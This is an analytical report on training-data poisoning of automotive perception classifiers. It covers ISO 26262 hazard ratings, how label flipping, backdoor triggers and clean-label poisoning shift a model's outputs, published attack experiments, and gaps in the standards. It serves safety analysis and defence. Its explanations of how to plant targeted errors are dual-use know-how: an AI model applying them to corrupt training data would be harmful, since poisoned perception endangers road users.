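# Hazard Analysis of Training-Data Poisoning in Safety-Critical Learned Perception

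## Background: learned perception and the automotive hazard analysis

Learned perception is software that uses a model fitted to examples to turn sensor data into labels or objects. Vehicles use it to find other road users, read signs and judge the surface ahead. The model's behaviour comes from the examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote, so anyone who can corrupt the examples can change the behaviour. A careful attacker leaves the model working well except for one dangerous mistake that the attacker has chosen.

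Automotive engineers rate how dangerous a mistake is using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The rating depends on how badly the mistake can hurt someone, how common the driving situation is in which it matters, and how well people can still avert the harm. Engineers developed HARA for systems such as steering, brakes and airbags, which can break or contain programming errors. Its ratings may not mean the same thing when someone chose the mistake on purpose.

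### From camera image to brakes

A car with a forward-facing camera approaches a dip in the road where rain has collected. The camera delivers one frame, a grid of pixels with a few colour values each. The perception model puts these values through a long series of multiplications and simple non-linear steps, using millions of constants called parameters, and produces one score for each possible class. A road-surface classifier has only a few classes. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) gives an example with six, ordered from harmless to hazardous: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. The software converts the scores into shares that add up to one and outputs the class with the largest share.

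That label goes to the planner, the software that sets the car's speed and path. If the label is "water", the planner lowers its target speed, and a controller turns the new target into a brake command. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) describes how a vehicle that recognises a waterlogged stretch can slow down, reconfigure its traction control and adjust its suspension before reaching it. A camera is useful for this because it captures the road ahead, whereas an inertial sensor, which measures the motion of the car's body, registers a puddle only once the car is in it.

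In this simple arrangement, the planner receives only the label, not the image. If the label is wrong, the car can still arrive too fast even when every later component works as designed.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define wrong outputs in a way that is useful for safety work. They describe a perception task as a function *T* that assigns the true answer to every input, and the component that performs the task as a function *C* that is meant to approximate *T*. The answers are labels for a classifier and sets of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where each object is, for an object detector. A misperception is any input *x* for which *C(x)* differs from *T(x)*.

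By that definition misperceptions are common, and most are harmless. A detector that misses a vehicle far down the road has misperceived, but the car may not need to act any differently. Salay and colleagues therefore call misperceptions hazardous only when a run of them triggers the wrong manoeuvre in a driving scenario where that manoeuvre is dangerous. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection. The detector misses an oncoming vehicle over several frames, the car begins its turn, and the two collide because the other driver cannot stop. They describe such runs as patterns, for instance "misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames".

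Accuracy over a set of test images is therefore a weak guide to how dangerous the road-surface classifier's errors are, since it counts every error alike. A single stray "dry" among thirty frames of "water" probably changes nothing, at least if the planner smooths its inputs over time, but a model that has learned to label puddles "dry" is likely to repeat the error on frame after frame of the same puddle.

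### How the model acquires its behaviour

Engineers build such a classifier from a collection of road images, each with a label. In practice, the labels come from driver feedback or annotation tools (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025). Training starts with parameters that produce poor answers and adjusts them in small steps to improve the answers.

Each step needs a measure of how wrong the model currently is, called the loss. A common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy: for one image, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the share that the model gives to the class on the label. Suppose the image shows standing water and its label is "water". If the model gives "water" a share of 0.70, the loss is about 0.36. If it gives "water" only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. Training then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves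 the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

ω ← ω − β ∇L(ω, D)

Here ω stands for the parameters, D for the labelled data, L for the loss on D, and β for the learning rate, which sets the step size. After many such steps, the model gives high shares to the labelled classes. If the data are varied enough, it may also give high shares to the correct classes for images outside D.

The loss compares the model's output with the label, not with the actual road, so a false label changes the parameters in the same way as a true one. If someone labels the picture of standing water "dry", a model that correctly gives "dry" a probability of 0.05 incurs a loss of 3.0. The training step treats this correct output as a large error and adjusts the parameters to give "dry" a higher probability.

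Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This report concerns targeted poisoning, in which the model makes one kind of error chosen by the attacker and otherwise works normally.

In federated learning, vehicles keep their own images, train the model locally and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. This spares the manufacturer from collecting private images and moving them over mobile networks, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the labels.

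### The hazard analysis step by step

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts an older and more general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. HARA is in Part 3, which covers the concept phase and whose second edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. Its aim is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, since no one can remove all risk, and "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. The consultancy Kugler Maag concedes in its guide to the procedure that this leaves the analyst without an objective benchmark. The standard makes the judgement manageable by using the classes described below.

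The analysis starts with an item definition. An item is a vehicle-level function, such as steering, braking, headlights or cruise control, together with the system that carries it out. The definition sets out what the item should do, where its boundaries lie and how it interacts with its surroundings. It can leave out the internal design. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, stresses that HARA needs no detailed system or software architecture.

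Next, the analysts list the item's possible malfunctioning behaviour, meaning the ways it could depart from its design intent. To avoid relying on imagination alone, they can combine each function with a set of guide words. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, list "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". For headlights, "no" means the lights go out, and "unintended" means they come on by themselves. The analysts discard pairings that make no sense, such as "more" for a function whose output is only on or off.

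Whether a malfunction is dangerous depends on the situation, so the analysts combine each malfunction with driving situations, such as city traffic, a motorway in rain or reversing out of a garage. A combination that can injure someone is a hazardous event. Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that fail in the dark on a winding country road. The same failure at noon would hardly count. The analysis covers injury to people inside or outside the vehicle, but not damage to the car or to the manufacturer's reputation.

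The analysts then give each hazardous event three ratings: severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
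| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The standard offers some help in defining the table's imprecise terms. For severity, it refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and accident researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6. An event is S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is more than 10%, and S2 if it is not S3 but the chance of a grade 3 to 6 injury is more than 10%.

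Exposure, the rating that people most often misread, describes how common the situation is. Kugler Maag states explicitly that the frequency of the fault does not affect the rating. Abbaspour and colleagues describe exposure as the likelihood of the hazard itself, which conflates the two. The rating can be based on duration or frequency. Duration suits a fault with an immediate effect. For headlights, the analyst estimates what fraction of driving time falls at night. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time is rated E4. Analysts often assume that a passenger car is driven 400 hours a year, which puts the threshold at 40 hours. Frequency suits a fault that stays hidden until the function is needed, such as an airbag that will not fire. In that case, the analyst counts how often the need arises.

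Controllability is whether the people in danger can react in time to avoid injury. The person reacting is usually the driver, but a pedestrian who jumps clear also counts. The rating assumes average drivers who are fit to drive and have ordinary training, and it is C3 if fewer than 90% of them would avoid harm.

The analysts use the three classes to look up the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A rating of QM, for quality management, means that ordinary good engineering practice is enough and no ASIL applies.

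| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut for determining the ASIL by adding the class numbers for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM. The shortcut works only when all three class numbers are at least 1, because a zero in any of them means no ASIL is assigned.

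Adding the ratings relies on the fairly strong implicit assumption that one class of severity trades evenly against one class of exposure or controllability. A deadly event in a rare situation (S3, E2, C3) gets the same B as a light injury in an everyday one (S1, E4, C3). Half of the 36 cells are QM and only one is D. The result is also sensitive to single judgements, because changing one rating by one class moves any event with an ASIL by a full level.

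The last step is to write a safety goal for each hazardous event that has an ASIL. A goal states what the vehicle must do or avoid, without specifying the technical solution. VDA gives the example "The system must prevent the battery from overcharging." One goal may cover several events, in which case it takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers break the goals down into requirements for hardware and software, and each requirement inherits the strictest level of the goals it serves.

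An ASIL's requirements depend on whether the part is hardware or software. For hardware, Schildbach gives target rates for random failures that violate a safety goal: 10 per billion hours of operation at ASIL D, and 100 at ASIL C and B. Software does not wear out, and its errors come from wrong specifications or wrong code, so its ASIL mostly governs how people develop and check it. A perception model is also software, so its ASIL has to act through the development process, which for a learned model ought to include collecting its data.

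The letter ratings are less objective than they look. The manufacturer, which carries the responsibility, decides which situations to examine and what an average driver can do. Published example ratings are not binding. Kugler Maag notes that the result depends on who carries out the analysis, which is why the standard calls for an independent review.

### A worked example: the steering-column lock

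An electronic steering-column lock is a good item to practise on because it has one simple function. When the driver parks and leaves, a small reversible electric motor blocks the steering column so that a thief cannot steer the car. When the driver returns with a valid key, the motor releases the column.

For the locking function, the guide word "no" describes a steering wheel that stays free when the car is parked. This makes the car easier to steal, but the analysis excludes it because theft injures nobody. For unlocking, "no" means the driver is stuck in a parking space, which is annoying but causes no injury. "Unintended" locking is hazardous because the column can lock while the car is moving.

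If the steering column locks at 80 km/h on a country road with bends and oncoming traffic, the driver cannot follow the next curve, and the car crosses into the opposite lane or leaves the road. Hitting an oncoming car or a tree at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads, so exposure is E4. The driver can still brake but cannot steer, and a claim that nine in ten drivers would stop unharmed is hard to justify, so controllability is C3. The ratings sum to 10, which gives the event ASIL D. The safety goal might be that the steering column must not lock while the vehicle is moving.

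The same malfunction while the car is slowly leaving a parking space might be rated S1, E3 and C1, which add up to 5 and give QM. The safety goal covers both events, so it is assigned the higher rating, ASIL D.

Industry practice fits this result. Huf offers electronic locks that meet requirements up to ASIL D (*steering column locks*), and *Demonstration of Automotive Steering Column Lock using Multicore AutoSAR® Operating System* (2012) describes a lock built on a microcontroller capable of ASIL D. The paper also notes that the lock hardware has no single safe state, because safety also requires an interlock in the wider vehicle system. Many other items do have a safe state, often simply "off", that they can switch to when something goes wrong.

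The rating did not depend on why the column locked. A corroded contact, a software bug and a burst of electrical interference would all lead to S3, E4 and C3. HARA starts from the vehicle's behaviour and works outwards to roads and people, so analysts can apply it to a learned model without explaining what its millions of parameters do. This starting point also limits HARA. VDA considers it suited to software-based functions only to a limited extent, for the related reason that it works above the level of the software's design.

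### The running case: standing water reported as dry road

The following sections use the example of a camera-based road-surface classifier of the kind described above. Someone has corrupted part of its training data, and the model now classifies standing water as dry road. It still classifies ice, snow and dry road correctly, so a test drive in fine weather does not reveal the error.

On a wet day the car comes to the flooded dip. The camera delivers a clear picture and the processor computes without error, but the classifier outputs "dry", so the planner keeps a speed suited to a dry road. If the water is deep enough and the car fast enough, the car aquaplanes: its tyres ride up on a film of water and lose contact with the road. Braking and steering then have little effect until the car slows down or leaves the water.

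The harm from a misclassification depends on whether it overstates or understates the danger. A classifier that mistook dry road for standing water would make the car brake unnecessarily, and Liu and Papadimitratos observe in *FedTrident* that such cautious errors mainly reduce traffic efficiency. An attacker who wants to hurt someone will therefore make the model understate the danger.

In HARA terms, the item is the function that adapts the car's speed to the road surface. The guide word is "no", meaning that the car does not slow down where the surface makes it necessary. The driving situation is an approach to standing water at a speed that would be safe on a dry road, and the hazardous event is the resulting loss of grip, together with whatever is alongside or ahead. "Malfunction" may not be the right word, since every component behaves as its parameters specify. The same car might fall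 under SOTIF, which covers functions that perform inadequately without a malfunction, or under TARA, the corresponding analysis for attacks.

This description does not yet include the facts needed for the ratings. Severity depends on the car's speed when it reaches the water and on what it may hit. Exposure depends on how much of its driving takes place where water collects, and controllability depends on whether anyone is at the wheel and watching the road.

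## Targeted data poisoning and how its effect is measured

The attacker wants the road-surface classifier to label "water" inputs as "dry". "Water" is the source class, the true class of the inputs to be misclassified, and "dry" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give them instead. The model must still classify inputs from the other classes correctly, because a model that fails at everything is unlikely to be deployed.

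### Indiscriminate poisoning, altered inputs and honest mistakes

Some poisoning aims to degrade a model's overall performance. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an attack that cut a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 99.90% to 10.6% by adding faint perturbations to its training images. The attacker must alter almost the whole dataset, since accuracy remained above 90% when 5% of the images stayed clean. A second network, built to tell altered images from clean ones, was right more than 99% of the time even at the weakest setting. A manufacturer would notice a classifier that gets about nine signs in ten wrong, so the attack would probably delay a release rather than cause a crash.

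An attacker can also alter what the sensor receives on the road instead of the training data. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, treat data, model and input as separate attack surfaces. For altered input, they describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80. Such an attacker has to arrange the scene for each victim. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, likewise note that feeding false pulses to a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, takes synchronised hardware close to the victim and in its line of sight. An attacker who poisons the training data acts only once, perhaps months earlier, and every copy of the model carries the error.

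An annotator's honest mistake affects training exactly as the same wrong label from an attacker would, but an attacker can choose where the wrong labels fall. Suppose a road-surface dataset has 1,000 images in each of six classes, and annotators mislabel 2% of them at random. Of the 120 wrong labels, about 20 fall on water images, and about 4 of those 20 are "dry". An attacker with 120 wrong labels can instead use them all to label water images "dry". The dataset's overall error rate is still 2%, but 12% of the water images are now labeled "dry", the most dangerous error for that class.

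Annotators confuse classes that look alike, so their errors are not random. For example, a shallow film of water under a bright sky can look like several things. A lopsided pattern of errors is a good reason to examine a dataset more closely, but it does not prove that anyone intended it.

### How corrupted examples change what the model learns

Label flipping changes the labels of some training examples and leaves the images alone, so the model has to fit examples that contradict each other. Take a group of water images so similar that the model cannot tell them apart, and let *q* be the fraction of them with the label "dry". If the model gives "water" a share *p* and "dry" the rest, the average cross-entropy loss over the group is

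−(1 − *q*) ln *p* − *q* ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = 1 − *q*, so the model does best by reproducing the proportions of the labels. With *q* = 0.3, it gives "water" a share of 0.70 and still outputs "water". The output changes to "dry" only when *q* exceeds one half.

Real images differ from one another, so the change is more gradual than this. An image that the clean model only narrowly classified as "water" may be misclassified after a few labels are flipped, while an obvious flood may still be classified correctly after many more. Label flipping therefore tends to reduce accuracy across the whole source class, and testing that class separately can reveal the drop.

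In a backdoor attack, the corrupted examples contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. In the simplest version, the labels are wrong only where the trigger appears. Because the trigger does not occur in clean data, no clean example contradicts the corrupted ones, and the model can fit both by learning the ordinary rule plus one exception. This is probably why backdoors can work with a small share of the data and reduce ordinary performance so little. However, the attack works only when the trigger is present on the road. A classifier trained on flipped labels might misclassify any puddle, whereas a backdoored one would classify the flooded dip correctly unless the trigger, such as a particular sign, stood beside it.

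Clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels for a reviewer to find by comparing each image with its label. Parsons and Li (2026) explain in *Mirage* that the attacker alters only the scene, adding the trigger to examples of the target class, whose labels remain correct. The model learns to treat the trigger as a feature of the target class. When the trigger later appears on an object of another class, it makes the model more likely to predict the target class. For the road-surface classifier, the corrupted examples would be pictures of dry road, correctly labelled "dry", that all contain the same odd object.

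Planting a backdoor is harder with correct labels than with false ones. A false label directly trains the model to associate the trigger with the class, whereas with a correct label the model can learn the class from its usual features and not rely on the trigger. An attack can be both clean-label and a backdoor, as in *Mirage*, because "clean-label" describes how the corruption enters the data and "backdoor" describes when the error appears.

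### Source recall and attack success rate

Both metrics come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts test examples by their true class and by the label the model gave them. Write *M*(*i*, *j*) for the number of examples of class *i* that the model labels *j*, and *N*(*i*) for the number of examples of class *i*. For a source class *s* and a target class *t*:

source recall = *M*(*s*, *s*) / *N*(*s*)

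attack success rate = *M*(*s*, *t*) / *N*(*s*)

A backdoor's success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's label. The invented counts below show what might happen to 100 test images of standing water.

| Label given to 100 water images | Dry | Wet | Water | Fresh snow | Melted snow | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3 | 14 | 80 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Poisoned model | 38 | 9 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

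Poisoning lowers source recall from 80% to 50% and raises the attack success rate from 3% to 38%. The clean model already classified three puddles as dry, so poisoning accounts for only 35 of the 38 percentage points. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the clean model's rate, which many papers omit.

The success rate rises by more than recall falls because the poisoned model also labels as "dry" five images that the clean model labelled "wet". Recall does not change when one wrong label replaces another, but the difference matters for planning because "wet" still calls for some caution. Recall would also fall if the model started labelling puddles "ice", which would only slow the car down. The success rate therefore reflects the hazard more closely, although a drop in recall is easier to detect for someone who does not know which target the attacker chose.

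### Why overall accuracy barely moves

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by how common each class is in the test set. If *π*(*s*) is the source class's share of the test images and no other class changes, then

change in accuracy = *π*(*s*) × change in source recall

With six equally common classes, a fall from 80% to 50% in one class lowers overall accuracy by 30/6 = 5 points. If every class started at 80%, overall accuracy drops to 75%, which an engineer might attribute to an unlucky training run.

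Assuming equal classes also overstates the drop in overall accuracy, because standing water is rare in ordinary driving. If it makes up 2% of the test images, the same 30-point fall in accuracy on water images lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. In a test set of 6,000 images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the drop would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Scoring the 120 water images separately would show the 30-point fall, with a standard error of about 4 points.

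Reporting recall for each class takes little extra work and is an effective check against label flipping, but it does little to detect a backdoor. A clean test set contains no triggers, so accuracy and recall for the source class can both look normal, and the tester does not know which inputs to try.

### Experiments on driving perception

Recent attacks on centrally trained perception models, which one developer trains on one pool of data, have mostly been backdoors. The reported success rates are high, but the definition of success differs in almost every paper.

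In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic-sign recognition using a trigger that is visible only under an ultraviolet lamp. They tested two object detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On 104 photographs of real signs, the models misread the sign as a stop sign in 96% to 100% of cases, which is an error on the side of caution. Their "hiding" attack, which makes the model miss the sign altogether, is more like the water case, and it worked in 94% to 100% of cases.

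The detectors' mean average precision (mAP) on clean images fell by only 0.14% on average. mAP summarises how well a detector finds and classifies objects, averaged over the classes. The attacker in this experiment controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model, so the result is better evidence about models that a developer downloads than about models that a developer trains on corrupted data.

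Lane detection looks less vulnerable when it is tested outside the dataset. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data with realistic triggers, such as a patch of mud, to try to make lanes vanish, shift sideways or rotate. For LaneATT, one of the four models they tested, the attacks had an average success rate of 76% on CULane, a large set of mostly urban driving images, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.2%. The 76% combines different measures, because success is the share of lanes that disappear for the first aim, but a share of lane points, with a tolerance of 20 pixels, for the other two.

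They then took 100 photographs on closed roads, with traffic cones as triggers, and the sideways shift worked in 57% of them. The comparable figure for the same shift on dataset images is 74%, though the trigger there was mud. Further training on clean data reduced that 74% only to 64%.

Lidar detectors draw a box around each object in a cloud of measured points. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI, a standard driving dataset, changing both the point clouds and the labels. Their trigger looked like an ordinary rear-window sign. They measured success as the proportion by which the box around the car shrank. On about 500 outdoor recordings with the sign on a real car, success ranged from 90% to 96% across three lidar detectors and one that combines lidar with a camera, while clean mAP stayed around 90%. Two earlier attacks, which the researchers rebuilt with a sign of the same shape,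 reached only 34% to 50% on the same recordings, so results from edited data evidently do not carry over to real sensors automatically.

Parsons and Li needed to alter far less data, 16 of 3,260 KITTI frames (0.5%), and they left every label correct. PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, then reported a pedestrian or cyclist with the trigger as a car in 73% of cases. When the trigger was a random cluster of points in both training and testing, the rate was 42%.

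That 31-point gap measures the benefit of designing the trigger carefully. It does not isolate the effect of poisoning, because the comparison model was also poisoned. With either pattern, the detector lost the original pedestrian or cyclist almost every time. The test also counted any car reported nearby with a confidence of at least 0.1, a low threshold. Clean mAP fell by 6.1 points to 57.5, which a careful developer might well notice. Sixteen frames seem too few to cause that drop alone, so the extra round of training may account for part of it. The test was a simulation with a single training run.

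*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a vehicle would do. It attacks a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video and passes its internal representation to a module that plans the car's path. In 5% of the training clips, the attackers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the next four, which show no rider, unaltered. The model learned to predict that such riders vanish. A reviewer would find no false label, because the frames the model is trained to predict are genuine footage.

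When the rider appeared in a test, the planning module failed to yield in 90.3% of cases, against 17.5% with a clean model. The planned paths on ordinary clips were no less accurate than before. But the backdoor was not very selective. A rider in blue triggered the same unsafe plan in 30% of cases, and a yellow bicycle triggered it in 37%. An ordinary road user might therefore trigger such an error with no attacker present.

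| Experiment | Model and data | Share poisoned | Success rate | Clean performance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Two sign detectors, two vision-language models; two public sign datasets | Attacker controls training | 94–100% | Detector mAP down 0.14% | 104 photographs of real signs |
| Liao and colleagues | LaneATT; CULane | 10% | 76% on dataset images, 57% on photographs | Accuracy 75.0% to 74.2% | Dataset images and 100 closed-road photographs |
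| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Three lidar detectors, one camera-lidar detector; KITTI | 15% | 90–96% | mAP about 90% | About 500 outdoor recordings |
| Parsons and Li | PointPillars; KITTI | 0.5% | 73% | mAP 63.6 to 57.5 | Edited dataset scans |
| Shuai and colleagues | VaViM world model with VaVAM planner; nuScenes | 5% | 90% unsafe plans | Path error no worse | Edited dataset video |

### From labels to the vehicle's behaviour

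None of these five experiments used a poisoned model to control a moving vehicle. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the AI component and not the vehicle. Shuai and colleagues measured effects up to the planned path, but they did not measure collisions in a closed-loop test, where each decision changes what the car's sensors detect next.

Closed-loop tests of run-time attacks suggest how much this step can matter. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share sensor data with each other. In simulation, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. A success rate for the false position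 alone would not have distinguished these four runs from the six in which the car did not brake late. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also judged their run-time attack by where the car ended up. A display on the vehicle in front diverted the car on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

For the flooded dip, the missing quantity is the car's speed when it reaches the water, which a per-image success rate does not determine. Suppose the success rate is the invented 38%, and the planner treats the road as dry only if the model classifies more than half of 30 successive frames as dry. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the planner would treat about 6% of puddles as dry. If the model misread a given puddle in either every frame or none, the figure would be 38%. The true figure is probably closer to 38%, since successive frames look similar, but a test set of unrelated photographs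 cannot show how close.

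## Fault, insufficiency or attack: how the standards classify poisoned data

Suppose a test engineer finds that a road-surface classifier classifies standing water as dry road. The engineer does not know whether the training set had too few examples of puddles, an annotator was careless, or someone changed the labels on purpose. The manufacturer still has to decide which standard applies, because that determines which team handles the problem and what methods it uses.

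Four documents could plausibly apply, and each classifies the same classifier's problem differently. Under ISO 26262, the classifier has a malfunction. Under ISO 21448, it has a functional insufficiency. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, its error is the result of a threat. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, the error is a deficiency of an AI element or its data.

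### Malfunction or insufficiency

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It excludes a system's "nominal performance" (ISO, 2018), so it does not cover a function that works as specified but not well enough. The function in the running case should slow the car for water but does not, which fits the idea of a malfunction as a departure from design intent. The wrong labels also resemble a programming error, because the developers built them into the product and every copy has them.

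On the other hand, every part of the car works as built. The classification depends on whether the data count as part of the design. ISO (2018) offers some support for counting at least the trained parameters, because it defines calibration data as values that engineers apply to the software after building it, such as an engine's idle speed. A network's parameters arguably fit that definition, although there are millions of them and no engineer chose them individually.

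The scope of ISO 26262 does not mention deliberate manipulation. The 2018 edition added some references to cybersecurity, which *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (Ward, 2019) summarises. The requirements on safety culture include effective communication with related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. An annex describes where safety and security work might meet, but it is guidance only, and the standard gives safety teams no method for analysing an attacker.

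ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, fits the classifier's behaviour better, and ISO (2022) notes that hazards that arise without a fault are particularly relevant to machine learning. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. It contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition in the driving scenario activates it. At the flooded dip, the water is the triggering condition, the classifier's tendency to misread it is the insufficiency, the label "dry" is the resulting output insufficiency, and the car's failure to slow down is the hazardous behaviour. With a backdoor, the triggering condition is the water together with the attacker's trigger.

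ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats" from its scope. Its table of causes assigns insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 itself and attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, and a poisoned classifier belongs in both rows. The standard's provisions on misuse do not settle the classification, because its definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations and any use of the system with intent to harm.

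The exclusion is hard to apply because it depends on the cause, and the test engineer sees only the behaviour. A workable reading is that ISO 21448 excludes the analysis of attackers, but a team that finds a dangerous weakness treats it as an insufficiency until it knows more. ISO does not state this explicitly. It does acknowledge that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it handles them separately from ISO 26262 because the countermeasures differ.

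Those countermeasures work less well against an attacker. One of ISO's examples of a validation target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Such a run is good evidence if dangerous conditions occur at their natural rate. It would probably expose flipped labels if it included enough rain, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a trigger that test drivers are unlikely to meet even if they drive for twice as long.

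### An attack that takes place outside the vehicle

*ISO/SAE 21434* (2021) is the only one of the four documents written to address attacks. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario, and a threat scenario as a potential cause of harm to something worth protecting.

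Poisoning fits these definitions but happens outside the standard's scope. Under the standard, systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, "can be considered" but are not in scope. The labelled images, the annotation tool and the training computers are outside the vehicle. The copy of the classifier in the car is in scope, but it is already poisoned when it arrives. A manufacturer could sign the update, encrypt it and check it on arrival, and still deliver the poisoned model to every car.

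The standard does not require analysts to examine the training process, but they can choose to include it. The standard's definition of a weakness covers flaws in a process or procedure, which would include an annotation workflow that lets one person change thousands of labels without review.

The next edition will probably keep this boundary. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the working group, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the scope will not change and that the new edition will exclude external systems and refer to other standards that cover them. The group expected to start work in 2026 and take at least three years, so the new edition is unlikely before 2029.

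### A deficiency of the AI element or its data

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing the wrong labels themselves. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers undesired behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements in the vehicle (ISO, 2024). An engineer who suspects the labels could sensibly start with its chapter on data, which has separate parts on the safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance of datasets.

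The specification does not settle whether poisoned data is a malfunction or an insufficiency. According to its introduction, it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies (ISO, 2024). It leaves hazard analysis to those two standards, so it does not produce a rating of its own. Its scope does not mention attacks. A dataset check might catch 120 flipped labels whether or not someone flipped them deliberately, but a team that assumes errors are accidental will look for accidental errors, which are spread over many classes.

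| Document | What the poisoned classifier is | Deliberate manipulation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | A malfunction | Not in the scope statement; guidance on working with cybersecurity staff | Working draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ISO 21448:2022 | A functional insufficiency | Scope excludes cybersecurity threats | Working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | The result of a threat | The main subject, but only for systems in the vehicle | Start planned for 2026, three years or more |
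| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | A deficiency of an AI element or its data | Not in the scope statement | Marked for revision in February 2026 |

None of the revisions has yet closed the gap. ISO's listed scope for the new ISO 26262 still refers to malfunctioning behaviour, and its listed scope for the new ISO 21448 still excludes cybersecurity threats. These listings are weak evidence about the final texts, because the drafts are at an early stage and both scopes appear to be copied from the published editions. ISO has decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), but in March 2026 it abandoned a proposed second part on general requirements.

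### What the law requires

These documents are voluntary, although ISO (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as increasingly a requirement in practice, partly because it helps manufacturers comply with UN rules. The main rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to cars, vans, trucks and buses. Before an authority approves a new vehicle type, the manufacturer must hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and show that it has assessed and treated the risks to that type. It must also manage risks from suppliers and service providers, which would include a company that labels images. The regulation's list of threats includes back-end servers related to vehicles in the field, so a computer used only for training might fall outside it.

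Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning"). However, Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws from most of the Act's obligations, including Article 15. Those laws include the type-approval laws for motor vehicles. Article 15 therefore does not bind car manufacturers directly, but it may eventually affect them, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the type-approval laws.

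### TARA step by step

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the part of ISO/SAE 21434 that corresponds to HARA. Its steps are modular, so analysts can repeat or reorder them. The following order is common, and the running case shows what each step produces.

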